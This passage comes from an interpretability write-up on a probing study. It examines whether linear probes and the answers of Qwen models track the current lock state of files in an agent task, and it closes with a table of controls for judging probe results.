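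A probe that read only the last written value would rank the outdated cases in reverse, with an AUROC near 0. These probes scored slightly above chance, so they must have picked up something else as well, possibly the agent's own notes. The prompts left out the agent's earlier reasoning but kept the replies that followed, and a reply could state a lock value the agent had just worked out. Mouseli and Moayedi did not count such statements when they sorted written values into current and outdated.

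### Histories that differ in one opening value

Matched prompts largely prevent notes from helping the probe. Mouseli and Moayedi wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the opening lock value of one log file. The job then toggled that file's lock once in half of the pairs and never in the other half. Apart from the opening list and any toggle announcement, no line contained both the file's name and a lock word.

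After a toggle, the file is locked in the copy that opened with "unlocked". The table shows how often each classifier gave that copy the higher score for "locked". It covers 122 pairs of each kind for Qwen3-8B, without reasoning at the current turn.

| Classifier | Correct order, no toggle | Correct order, one toggle |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 100% | 0% |
| Probe, layer 8 | 91% | 11% |
| Probe, layer 12 | 90% | 25% |
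| Probe, layer 16 | 90% | 38% |
| Probe, layer 20 | 85% | 51% |
| Probe, layer 32 | 80% | 39% |

The comparison between layers 8 and 20 is the study's best evidence about what the probes detect. At layer 8, the probe followed the outdated value almost as consistently as TF-IDF did. At layer 20, it no longer did, but it ordered the toggled pairs no better than chance. The flat curve from ordinary prompts does not show this change because the written value is still correct for most files in those prompts.

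For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe at layer 24 ordered 65% of the toggled pairs correctly. That could be a sign of some updating, but layer 24 was the best of six layers, and the result rests on only 65 pairs from 23 episodes.

### The model's own answers

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the model about the lock. This readout comes from the model's answers and involves no probe. They added a question such as "Is gamma.log currently locked?" and the beginning of a reply, then compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

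s = log p(locked) − log p(unlocked)

For each matched pair, they took s for the copy in which the file is now locked and subtracted s for the copy in which it is now unlocked. A positive difference means the answers follow whether the file is currently locked.

| Average difference in s | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No toggle, no reasoning | +9.04 | +2.83 |
| One toggle, no reasoning | −1.25 | −0.22 |
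| One toggle, after the model's own reasoning | +10.73 | +0.59 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers favoured the outdated value after a toggle, though much less strongly than they favoured the correct value when nothing had changed. With reasoning, they favoured the updated value, so the model could work out the new lock state from the same history when it wrote out the steps.

### What the agent then did

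Moving an unlocked log file helps complete the task, while trying to move a locked one breaks the rule. The next table shows how many times Qwen3-8B chose to move the file in the 122 pairs.

| History and reasoning | Tried to move the file when locked | Moved the file when unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| No toggle, no reasoning | 6 | 22 |
| One toggle, no reasoning | 17 | 4 |
| One toggle, own reasoning | 4 | 37 |
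| One toggle, reasoning written for the other copy | 39 | 4 |

After a toggle, the agent's actions followed the outdated lock state when it did not reason, as its answers did, but followed the current state when it used its own reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave it the reasoning written for the other copy, the agent acted on that reasoning and tried to move the locked file in 39 pairs.

Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently. In 303 toggled pairs, reasoning reduced its attempts to move the locked file from 98 to 7 but barely changed how often it moved the unlocked file (13 times without reasoning, 12 with it).

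Outdated values explain only a few of the errors in full episodes. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned. In 106 of the 112 such errors on log files, the file's last written value was "locked" and the job had not toggled it since. The model's answers about unchanged locks were almost perfect on a separate set of prompts, with an AUROC of 0.99.

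Even giving the agent the correct state didn't solve the problem. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every file's lock status and location just before the command. Without reasoning, 21 of Qwen3-8B's 43 attempts targeted locked files when it had no table, and 32 of 101 did when it had one. The error rate per attempt fell, but the number of errors rose.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found a similar gap between available information and behaviour. They gave models conversations in which a user's preference changed several times. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a linear probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 3.2–6.4% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But the conversations stated each new value, so that probe could succeed by identifying the latest written update, which the lock probes could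 not do after a toggle.

### Whether the probe read the right token

The lock probes' low accuracy may reflect the choice of token more than what the model represents. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described seven boxes, listed changes to their contents, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last token, probes on CodeLlama-13B were almost 90% accurate at telling whether an object mentioned in the text was in the named box. Probes for which box held each object were less than 30% accurate, though still above chance (about 12%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information once they reach a query about one box, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

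The lock probes read a token that came before the agent named a file for its next command, so the model may not yet have worked out whether any particular file was locked. *Excess Separability* describes a negative probe result as weak evidence that a representation is absent, because the probe tests only linear decoding at the chosen position.

Mouseli and Moayedi also trained probes on activations at the end of a question about one file, where the AUROC reached 0.98–0.99 in late layers. But this question came after the agent's latest reply, which may already have stated whether the file was locked. Qwen3-8B's answers didn't follow a toggle of the lock even when the question named the file. Probing the toggled pairs at the end of a question asked before the reply would better test whether the updated lock state is decodable there.

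### Whether the decoded direction affects the output

To test whether the model uses these directions, Mouseli and Moayedi copied either whole activations or only their components along one direction between matched prompts without toggles. At the final token of the question, copying along the logistic probe's direction transferred at most 2% of the difference between the two answers, even though the probe had a near-perfect AUROC. Copying along the difference of means between matched prompts transferred about as much as copying the whole activation. For the agent's next command, the directions that affected the answers transferred at most 2% of the difference.

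They also shifted Qwen3-8B's activations along probe directions in 36 settings. No setting changed the answer about one file without also changing the answers about others. The near-zero transfer shows that the logistic direction is a poor way to control the answer, but other directions at the same token clearly affect it.

### A table for judging a probe result

Barez and colleagues recommend six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, causal tests and stable results across random seeds and data splits. The table combines these with the confounds that matter most for world states. "Not run" means that Mouseli and Moayedi report no result for that check.

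| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would exclude it | Lock experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised its training labels | Shuffled labels and held-out examples | Real score well above shuffled scores | Excluded: 0.791 against 0.490 |
| Near-copies leaked across the split | Keep each episode on one side | Score stays high | Excluded for turns of the same episode |
| The best layer was lucky | Choose the layer on separate data | Score stays high on the test set | Excluded: validation episodes chose the layer |
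| One split happened to be favourable | Repeat with new splits and seeds | Similar scores each time | **Not run** |
| Words in the prompt predict the state | Strong text-only baseline | Clear gain over the baseline | Not excluded: gain of 1.6 points, interval includes 0 |
| The probe reads the last written value | Matched pairs with one toggle | Correct order after the toggle | Not excluded: 11–51% correct for Qwen3-8B |
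| Token embeddings or untrained mixing suffice | Input embeddings and a random-weight network | Clear gain over both | **Not run** |
| Prompt format predicts the state | One format or a crossed design | Score stays high when format carries no information about the state | Excluded: one chat format throughout |
| The probe works in only one format | Test it in new formats and templates | Score stays high | **Not run** |
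| A weak score reflects a nonlinear encoding | Small neural network as a probe | No gain over the linear probe | **Not run** |
| A weak score reflects the wrong token | Probe after a question names the file | Score stays low | Not excluded: AUROC of 0.98–0.99, but after the agent's latest reply |
| The decoded direction does not affect the output | Shift or copy activations along it | Output changes as the altered state requires | Not excluded: at most 2% of the effect on answers |
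| The model can do without the decoded state | Remove the direction, then refit the probe | Performance and decodability both fall, unlike with random directions | **Not run** |
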